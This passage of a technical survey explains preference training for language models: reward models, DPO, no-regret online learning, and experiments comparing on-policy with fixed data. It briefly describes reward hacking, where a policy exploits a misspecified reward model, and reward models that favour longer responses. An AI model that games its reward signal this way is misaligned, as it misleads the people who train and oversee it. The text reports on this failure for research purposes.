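# On-policy preference collection and the guarantees of no-regret online learning

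## Preference training, on-policy data and regret

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. A developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tunes it on written demonstrations, and only then trains it on comparisons. People, or automatic judges that are often other language models, choose between pairs of responses, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that responses like the chosen ones become more probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to demonstrate, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

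A developer can collect comparisons between model responses once, before training (fixed data), or can keep sampling new responses from the model as it changes and obtain labels for those (on-policy data). Researchers have reported better results with on-policy data in many experiments. An older theory from imitation learning, which analyzes dataset aggregation (DAgger) as no-regret online learning, seems to predict this advantage. Whether it does depends on how comparisons become a training signal and on what "regret" measures.

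### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π, which maps each prompt x to a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y.

Liu and colleagues give a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The dataset stores the prompt, the two responses and the choice. Such a label doesn't show whether accuracy, length or the note of caution influenced the choice, or how strongly.

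To get from many such choices to something an optimizer can use, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a labeler prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three points about 95 percent.

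A reward model is a model fitted to comparisons under this assumption. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score. They then train the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other. Liu and colleagues observe that if the score is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text, fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

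Comparisons do not fully determine a reward model's scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes no difference, so scores of 10 and 9 fit the data as well as scores of 1 and 0. This ambiguity is harmless because it does not change which policy is best. The absence of labels for some responses is a more serious problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a reward model's values away from the labeled data are extrapolations, "learned rather than observed". A reward model fitted to the responses of an early version of a language model therefore has to extrapolate when a later version writes differently. Liu and colleagues note that the formula also gives all raters the same preference mechanism, although real raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

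### The KL penalty and direct preference optimization

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the classic pipeline in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. In the last step a developer does not simply maximize the score, since an optimizer with a free hand would find text that the reward model overrates. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

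$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, justify the penalty because it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

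This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy, π*, multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for the reward and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. This is largest when π equals π*, where the divergence reaches its minimum of zero.

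Suppose the reference policy writes response A 80 percent of the time and response B 20 percent, and B scores one point higher. B's probability rises to about 40 percent with β = 1, about 65 percent with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9 percent with β = 0.1. A response with probability zero under the reference policy stays at zero however high its score.

For a real model nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers therefore approach the solution by reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model and makes a small, limited update. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the sampling and the separate reward model. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the policy:

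$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the troublesome term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains only quantities that a developer can compute. Substituting it gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which the optimizer minimizes over the trained policy π:

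$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In the example with β = 1, B's probability is about twice its reference value and A's is about three quarters of its reference value. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by exactly 1, which is B's lead in score. A policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and DPO fits that reward model directly to the comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly.

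Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for fixed data. In their outline, the reference policy generates pairs of responses, which people label once. They note that in practice developers would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from a model that is no longer available. In that case, they first fit the reference policy to the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between it and the model that wrote the data. The loss is the same whichever model wrote y⁺ and y⁻, so developers can also apply it to pairs that the current model has just written.

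### Two questions inside the word "online"

Papers often call training on fresh responses "online" and training on fixed data "offline". These terms conflate which model wrote the responses with who labels them and when.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy if the current model wrote the responses and off-policy if they came from elsewhere. They reserve "online" and "offline" for whether training keeps gathering fresh interaction or works from a fixed dataset. *Q-Probe* (2024) defines a setting as online if the developer can request a label for any response to a training prompt, and offline if the only labels are those already in the dataset. By that definition, a dataset of responses from the model under study can still be offline. *Humanline* (2025) summarizes recent work as agreeing that online training has the higher performance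 ceiling, but it explicitly uses "online" as shorthand for online and on-policy together, so the finding doesn't show which of the two properties produced the advantage.

The term "online" also leaves open who labels the data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines online preference training by the opportunity to collect more preference data during training, and the labeler may be a person or a scoring model. The two are mathematically interchangeable, but they differ in what they can add to the learner's knowledge of people. Most practical setups use one of four arrangements.

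| Arrangement | Who writes the responses | Who labels them, and when | New human judgments during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses, fixed labels | Earlier or other models | People or a judge, once, before training | None |
| Fresh responses, reward model trained once | The current model | A reward model fitted before this stage | None |
| Fresh responses, automatic judge | The current model | A language model, as training runs | None |
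| Fresh responses, raters in rounds | The current model or a very recent version | People, again in every round | Yes |

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of responses and labels. It requires the fewest resources because it involves no sampling during training, but all of its human judgments are about text that the model may become unlikely to write as it trains.

PPO with a reward model trained once is fully on-policy, since the current model writes every response it learns from. But the reward model is fixed before sampling begins, so it can only extrapolate from old choices when it scores a response unlike any in the comparison data. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit the weaknesses of a misspecified reward model, a failure known as reward hacking.

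An automatic judge can replace the reward model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two responses at each training step, a second language model picks one following an instruction, and the DPO loss is applied to that pair immediately. The survey justifies using a model as the judge by the prohibitive cost of human feedback. The judge may well have information that a given set of comparisons lacks, so the learner can gain something from its labels. However, its standard for a good response comes from its own earlier training and the developer's instruction, which stay fixed as the learner changes.

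When human raters give their preferences in rounds, they judge responses from the current model. Chen and colleagues describe a loop that fits this case if the labeler is a person. In each round, the developer draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, asks the labeler which is better, adds the answer to the pool of all comparisons so far, and refits on the whole pool. Chen and colleagues' version also adds a term to the fit favoring reward models that predict high returns, which encourages exploration. They observe that large, high-quality sets of preferences are expensive and slow to collect, which is why developers look for substitutes.

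Only this last arrangement brings in new human information after training has begun. If a model improves because a frozen reward model or an automatic judge scored its fresh responses, the improvement must come from better use of preferences that the scorer already encoded.

### Regret and follow-the-leader

In learning theory "online" has yet another meaning. Online learning is a game in rounds. In each round the learner commits to a choice, then finds out the loss function for that round and pays the loss of its choice. The theory does not require the losses to come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may even pick them to hurt the learner. A bound on the total loss alone would be hopeless under those terms, so the theory uses a relative measure. Regret after N rounds is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight:

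$$\mathrm{Regret}_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(x_n) - \min_{x}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(x)$$

Here x_n is the learner's choice in round n and ℓ_n is that round's loss function. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

Orabona (2019) introduces the idea in *Online Learning* with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared error. A simple strategy is follow-the-leader, which chooses whatever would have done best over all past rounds. For squared error, that is the average of the numbers so far. If the numbers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the learner opens with 0.5, its guesses are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 2/3.

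| Round | Guess | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.11 |

The learner's total loss is 1.61. The best fixed guess, 0.75, would have had a total loss of 0.75, so the regret is 0.86, or about 0.22 per round. Orabona proves that the regret after N rounds never exceeds 4 + 4 ln N, whatever the numbers are. After 1,000 rounds this bound is less than 32, or about 0.03 per round, and the per-round bound keeps falling as N grows.

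The proof compares the learner with a player who may include the current number in the average before guessing. This player's total loss is never more than that of the best fixed guess, a result called the be-the-leader lemma. The learner's regret is therefore at most the extra loss from leaving the current number out of the average. In round n, one new number can move the average only by an amount proportional to 1/n, which adds at most 4/n to the loss, and the sum of 4/n over N rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln N. The strategy works because the average settles down as rounds accumulate, and it doesn't assume that future numbers will resemble past ones.

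With other losses, the leader may keep changing. In an example from Orabona, the learner picks x between −1 and 1 and its loss is z·x, where the coefficient z is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1, starting with 1. After the first round the coefficients sum to −0.5, so the leader is x = 1. The next coefficient is 1, so the learner has a loss of 1. The sum is now 0.5 and the leader becomes x = −1, but the next coefficient is −1, so the loss is 1 again. The same happens in every later round, while always choosing 0 would have given a total loss of 0. The regret after N rounds is at least N − 3/2, and the average regret tends to 1 instead of 0.

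Breaking ties differently or using the past more carefully would not fix the rule, because an adversary can defeat any deterministic learner. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) considers two experts, one who always advises A and one who always advises B. The adversary knows the learner's prediction in advance and can make it wrong every time, so over N rounds the learner makes N mistakes and the better expert makes at most N/2. A learner can do better by choosing at random. If it gives each expert a weight, shrinks that weight after each of the expert's mistakes, and follows an expert with probability proportional to the weights, its expected number of mistakes is at most (1 + ε)L + (ln K)/ε, where L is the best expert's number of mistakes, K is the number of experts and ε is the rate of shrinking. With two experts, 1,000 rounds and L = 500, a well-chosen ε keeps the expected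 total to at most about 537, compared with 1,000 for the deterministic learner. Adding a regularizer, an extra term that keeps successive choices close together, is another way to address the jumping.

The guessing game differs from the alternating one in the shape of its loss. Its squared error curves upward around the minimum, which keeps the leader stable. The alternating game's loss is linear, so a small change in the total can move the leader from one end of the range to the other. *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* (Huang, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) describes follow-the-leader as known to perform well on convex losses with positive curvature. It also finds that regret on linear losses grows only logarithmically if the set of allowed choices has a curved boundary and the average loss vector stays away from zero. The alternating game fails the second condition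 because its average coefficient shrinks toward zero.

In preference training, refitting to every comparison collected so far is follow-the-leader. The choice in round n is a policy, the loss is how poorly it fits the labels gathered in that round, and the leader is the policy that best fits all the comparisons so far. Fixed data give the learner a single loss function, so there are effectively no rounds. With on-policy data, the loss changes between rounds, partly because each new policy writes the responses that are labeled next. Regret bounds allow for these changes, including the ones the learner causes.

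They promise less than the name suggests, however. Regret is relative to the best single choice, and if every available choice is poor, a no-regret learner will be poor as well. On a sequence of fair coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best fixed guess is close to 0.5 and loses about a quarter of a point in every round, and so, on average, does a learner with vanishing regret. The comparison also takes place on the losses that actually occurred, which in preference training means on responses that the learner's own policies wrote. (Chen and colleagues use "regret" for a different quantity, the gap in KL-penalized reward between the best possible policy and the policies that the learner deployed. A bound on that gap speaks directly to the quality of responses, and it needs stronger assumptions about the reward.)

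A no-regret guarantee therefore concerns how well a learner fits the labels on its own responses, averaged over rounds. The experiments with on-policy data instead test whether the final model's responses are better than those of a model trained on fixed data. This difference leaves open whether the guarantee explains why fresh responses help.

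## Experiments in which an automatic judge supplies the labels

Most experiments that compare on-policy with fixed data use an automatic judge, because human labels are slow to collect. Moving to on-policy data can change both the source of the responses and how long they stay in use. Several studies vary only one of these, and their results depend on where the fixed data came from.

### How often to refresh the responses

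Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of refreshing the model that generates the responses. They used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They trained one copy on responses generated by the other, and after every s updates they replaced the generating copy with the trained one. Training is fully on-policy when s = 1. In the offline version the generating copy never changes, so even the offline run uses the model's own responses, generated by its initial version.

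For chat, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair for DPO. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution, and a correct and an incorrect response formed the pair. A language model judges the answers on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figures below are win rates corrected for answer length.

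| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 judge) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
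| Refresh at every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, occasional refreshing did as well as constant refreshing. Math500 accuracy was 58.9 with a refresh every 100 updates and 58.7 with one at every update, well within the standard error of just over one point. The offline run stayed at 53.7. The chat results were similar, but the offline run was further behind. With GPT-4 as the judge, the AlpacaEval score was 53.2 offline, 81.6 with a refresh every 10 updates and 83.1 with one at every update.

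The match is less close on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where refreshing every 10 updates scored 43.0 against 50.4 for constant refreshing. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for chat, where a full pass through the prompts took only 32 updates. A chat run lasted 1,500 updates, so with a refresh every 10, up to 150 successive versions of the model wrote responses. These refreshes are infrequent by computing standards, but a developer using human raters would have to pay them in every round.

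The advantage of on-policy sampling does not depend on the DPO loss. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Fully on-policy GRPO scored 58.1 on Math500 and 75.2 on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4 judge, much closer to on-policy DPO than to offline DPO. In mathematics, fresh sampling sharply reduced the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities under both methods, so its responses became less varied. A training term that rewards entropy did not reliably prevent this.

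### A few rounds against several passes

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, tested a few rounds rather than a hundred. Their summarization experiment follows a 2024 design by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, who applied DPO to online AI feedback with Google's PaLM 2 models and found that training on fixed data stopped helping early. Kim and colleagues used the small open model Pythia-1.4B. In each of five rounds, it wrote two summaries per prompt, and a larger Pythia reward model picked the better one. The comparison run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Win rates were judged by gpt-5-mini and averaged over five repetitions. The on-policy model's win rate rose strongly, while the comparison run stopped improving after its first pass and then got worse.

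Both runs begin with the same responses and labels, so the experiment is a clean test of refreshing in most respects. However, five rounds produce five times as many distinct labeled comparisons as one, so some of the advantage may come from having more data.

For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with the reward model ArmoRM as the labeler. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three on-policy rounds of DPO raised it to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4, while three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3. The on-policy model was therefore ahead after two rounds. Without the length correction, it needed all three to get ahead, finishing at 43.5 against 41.2. On other benchmarks the advantage mostly disappears. Both models scored 67.1 on the knowledge test MMLU, and on TruthfulQA, which tests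 whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model trained on fixed data did better (57.2 against 55.5).

Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to coverage. Each update moves the model toward responses that are more informative about the target policy, so the next round's labels are more useful. Their experiments with another algorithm, REBEL, show that fresh responses do not help indefinitely if the objective drifts. REBEL fits changes in the policy's log-probabilities to differences in the reward model's scores, but it measures those changes from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference policy. In the earlier example with β = 1, where response B starts at 20 percent, one round raises B to 40 percent, which is the correct KL-penalized solution. The next round starts from 40 percent and raises B to 65 percent. After five rounds B is at 97 percent, because repeating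 the update has removed most of the penalty.

On AlpacaEval, REBEL scored 40.8, 43.0 and 43.8 in its first three rounds, then fell to 43.6 and 42.9. A corrected version, which subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed, improved in every round and ended at 44.1. REBEL's decline of only 0.9 points is weak evidence on its own, but it is in the direction the calculation predicts.

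These experiments fit the no-regret analysis only loosely. On-policy DPO, as Kim and colleagues define it, updates the policy on the newest batch alone, whereas follow-the-leader refits to everything collected so far. There are also too few rounds for a worst-case bound to be informative. In the guessing game of the previous section, the bound on average regret after three rounds is about 2.8, although no single loss can exceed 1. If regret explains gains that appear within three rounds, the actual regret must be lower than the worst-case bound.

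### Weak starting models

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) got results that depend heavily on the model. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds and tried every combination of fixed and on-policy data. The fixed data were other models' responses, taken from UltraFeedback. The judge, PairRM, relabeled these and labeled the on-policy responses, so the labeling rule was the same throughout. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

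| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three at the start, benefited from training on its own responses in both rounds. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, got worse when it trained on its own responses from the start. Zephyr did best with fixed data first and its own responses second, scoring 14 points higher than with two on-policy rounds. In a further test of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, fixed data gave better results in every paired comparison, but both models scored below 10 percent throughout, so the differences are small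 in absolute terms.

A weak model seldom writes a good response, and when both responses in a pair are poor, the judge's label shows only which is less poor. Sun and colleagues propose that training has an early stage, when a model needs varied examples of what the judge likes, and a later stage, when it needs good examples. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the fixed data but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr scored 13.5 with these pairs, about the same as with its own responses and far below the 20.8 it scored with fixed data. In the second round, after training on fixed data, it scored 29.3 with Llama-3's pairs, 33.3 with its own responses and 23.8 with more fixed data. Another model's good responses therefore provided more than half of the on-policy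 advantage in that round. The remaining four points or so came from Zephyr having written the responses itself, or from something that goes with that.

They also offer a practical test, in which the judge compares the model's own responses with the fixed ones and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. Before training, Llama-3's responses won 62 percent of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40 percent and Phi-2's 23 percent, so the test gave the right choice for all three. It failed in one case, after an on-policy round, when Zephyr's responses won 58 percent but fixed data still improved the model more.

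Phi-2's decline does not contradict a no-regret guarantee, because a model can learn to rank its own poor responses correctly without writing a good one.

Who wrote the responses mattered more in *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages. EuroLLM-9B did better than its baseline in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When a different model, aya-3B, wrote the responses and everything else stayed the same, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to who wrote the data and not to the data's quality. Zephyr's results with Llama-3's responses suggest that these two factors are harder to separate, since the value of those responses changed with Zephyr's stage of training.

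### What good fixed pairs can do

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations but not on preferences. A reward model from the Skywork series sorted the candidate responses into five grades. On UltraFeedback, when the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 across the grades of rejected response.

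The next experiment added the model's own responses, but only as rejected ones. Replacing 10 percent of the data with such pairs raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Replacing 20 percent brought no further gain. A small amount of on-policy data can thus help a good deal, provided that the chosen responses are good.

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO with a small β is nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses stay fixed and every rejected response comes from the current model. Because a model's probabilities must sum to one, the gradients of the log-probabilities of its own samples average to zero, so lowering the probability of those samples has almost no net effect. Consistent with this, DPO of this kind scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback, and plain fine-tuning on the chosen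 responses scored 35.8. This does not settle the value of fully on-policy data, where the model also writes the chosen responses and the best of them improve as the model does.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) went further and used no judge. They trained the same Tülu model on pairs of responses from two small outside models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and with 1.5 billion parameters, and always labeled the larger model's response as the better one. This raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. GPT-4o's labels for the Qwen pairs matched the size rule 80.5 percent of the time, and training on those labels gave 62.9.

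Their explanation is that DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so neither has to be better than what the model can already write. In a small demonstration, a Llama model that produced about 6 bold section headings per response was trained on pairs in which a response with 3 headings beat one with 2. Afterwards it produced 81. Fine-tuning on the responses with 3 headings reduced the number to about 4. DPO had extrapolated the difference between the paired responses far beyond the data, which is useful when the preferred responses are more correct but alarming when they just have more headings.

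Geng and colleagues found that fixed data from other models can produce large gains, but they did not include a run with refreshed responses, so their results don't show whether on-policy data would have produced larger ones. Developers have still adopted the recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose preference training uses such pairs to improve reasoning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses a set of these pairs, in which Qwen3-32B's responses are preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's. Naive training on them made Instella-MoE less accurate. Its developers suspected the mechanism that balances work between the parts of its network, and after they turned it off, training on the same pairs improved its responses.

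Later experiments found a weakness in the data themselves. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that if one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, a learner can tell them apart by style. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in a share p₊ of the chosen model's responses and a share p₋ of the rejected model's. Guessing the label from that feature alone then succeeds with probability

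$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_+ - p_- \rvert$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 percent, bullet points alone give the right label 75 percent of the time. More data from the same two models would not help, because the models would still differ in how often they use bullet points. In their experiments, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average when trained on responses from many models labelled by a judge, and lost 0.1 points on average when trained on data from single pairs of models. Adding more generating models, still without a judge, recovered some of the lost performance. Geng and colleagues had found the two kinds of data equally good for the larger OLMo-2-7B, so the weakness of single-pair data may not affect every model equally.

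The formula also suggests an advantage of on-policy pairs unrelated to regret. If one policy writes both responses, p₊ and p₋ are equal before anyone labels the pair, and authorship doesn't predict the label. Style can then predict the label only if the judge itself prefers that style. A single set of self-written pairs also has this property, even if it is never refreshed.

### Recovering the gain without new responses

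Iterative DPO often begins with a reward model fitted to the same fixed comparisons that ordinary DPO uses. The reward model then labels samples from the policy. By the data processing inequality, this labeling adds no information about preferences beyond what those comparisons contain. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, therefore asked why iterative DPO does better, and whether a developer can get the same improvement without sampling.

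They trained Pythia-2.8B on prompts from a public dataset of dialogues, with a larger "gold" reward model labeling preferences in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the same size as the policy, on those labels. It predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward model did. Their method, DP3O, uses this second model without sampling new responses. The model estimates the probability that the chosen response in each fixed pair is better, for example 70 percent, and the policy trains on a blend of that probability and the original label.

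| Method | Average win rate | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 2.67 |

The win rates average two comparisons, one against the model before preference training and one against the chosen responses in the dataset. DP3O closes half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO, which is generous given a difference of nearly five points, but they also report similar results for the two methods on the larger Mistral-7B. DP3O used no fresh responses, so they cannot explain the half of the gap it closes. The other half may not come entirely from fresh responses either, because iterative DPO sampled eight responses per prompt in each round and trained on the best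 and the worst, which gave it a wider choice of pairs than the fixed dataset offers.

### Consistent judges and similar graders

All of these judges apply a fixed rule. A reward model gives a response the same score in round five as in round one, however much the policy has changed. Labeler consistency and stationarity therefore hold by construction, so good results in these experiments cannot show what happens when either condition fails.

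Zhang and colleagues tested how much may depend on this by reversing a random share of the labels before fitting the reward model. With 30 percent reversed, the win rate of iterative DPO fell from 72.7 to 54.4 and that of offline DPO from 63.3 to 49.1, so the iterative version stayed ahead. With 45 percent reversed, offline DPO scored 37.6, while iterative DPO fell from round to round, from 19.3 to 11.3, because each new round trained the policy further on the reward model's errors. Random reversals are still a mild kind of error, because they do not depend on what the responses contain.

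A fixed judge also has to extrapolate as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) studies the use of a small model as a labeler for a stronger one. It warns that using such a labeler in online DPO may give suboptimal results unless the developer keeps updating it as the policy changes.

In the controlled experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the gold reward model both supplies the original labels and decides the win rates, so the results cannot reveal errors in its scoring. The other chat experiments use separate graders, but these are also language models and may share the labeler's preferences for length, formatting or a confident tone. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer during chat training because their reward model favored length, and they corrected for this when choosing which version of the model to keep.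 The same training raised the AlpacaEval score with the GPT-4o judge from 32.0 to 62.8, while accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0.

Their mathematics experiment avoids this problem because a program checks the answers against known solutions. On-policy training still beat offline training there by five points, so preferences shared by the labeler and the grader cannot explain the whole effect. But a correct answer is a simpler target than a human preference. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators on only about 65 percent of comparisons, so a model could improve much more by automatic judges' ratings than by people's.

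## Rounds of comparisons labeled by people

In a smaller number of projects, people have labeled fresh responses during training. Few of these projects set out to measure how much fresh responses helped, and using people makes this harder to measure. By a later round, a developer usually has more labels as well as newer ones, a stronger model writing the responses, and more practiced raters, and any of these could produce an improvement.

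### Labels throughout training or only at the start

The practice predates its use on chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. While each agent kept acting and learning, contractors watched pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers repeatedly refitted a reward model to all the comparisons so far. With 700 human labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

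In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the beginning of training. The number of labels stayed the same, at 700 per robotics task and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 per Atari game, but the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behavior had moved away from the clips used to train the reward model.

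This variant separates the effect of freshness from that of the amount of data, but a program, not a person, labeled the clips by comparing their true scores, so the labels were perfectly consistent. The early clips also came from agents that began by acting at random. A language model already writes fluent text before preference training, so relying on early samples may harm its performance much less. Christiano and colleagues still concluded that human feedback in general has to continue throughout training.

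Their runs with real people give only weak evidence about the timing of labels. One simulated robot, Hopper, improved irregularly, which they attribute to a contractor who departed from the usual labeling schedule. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. One possible reason they give is that contractors labeled at uneven rates, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the game.

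*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared offline and online collection using human labels. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and raters hired through the company Scale AI chose the best of four responses. For the offline runs, raters saw only responses from the original model. For the online runs, raters kept labeling responses from the current policy, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times during training, each time from scratch on all labels so far. Halfway through training, raters had supplied three quarters of the labels due after the initial batch.

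Online collection made no clear difference on two tasks that asked for a style of writing. With 5,000 labels each, raters split evenly between the online and offline models for cheerful text and favored the online model 52 to 48 for vivid description. These tasks needed little data, since 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000.

Summarization gave a different result. The next table shows how often raters preferred the online model with 60,000 labels to each alternative. Each figure is based on 1,024 posts or articles, and a majority vote of three raters decided each comparison.

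| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Offline model, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
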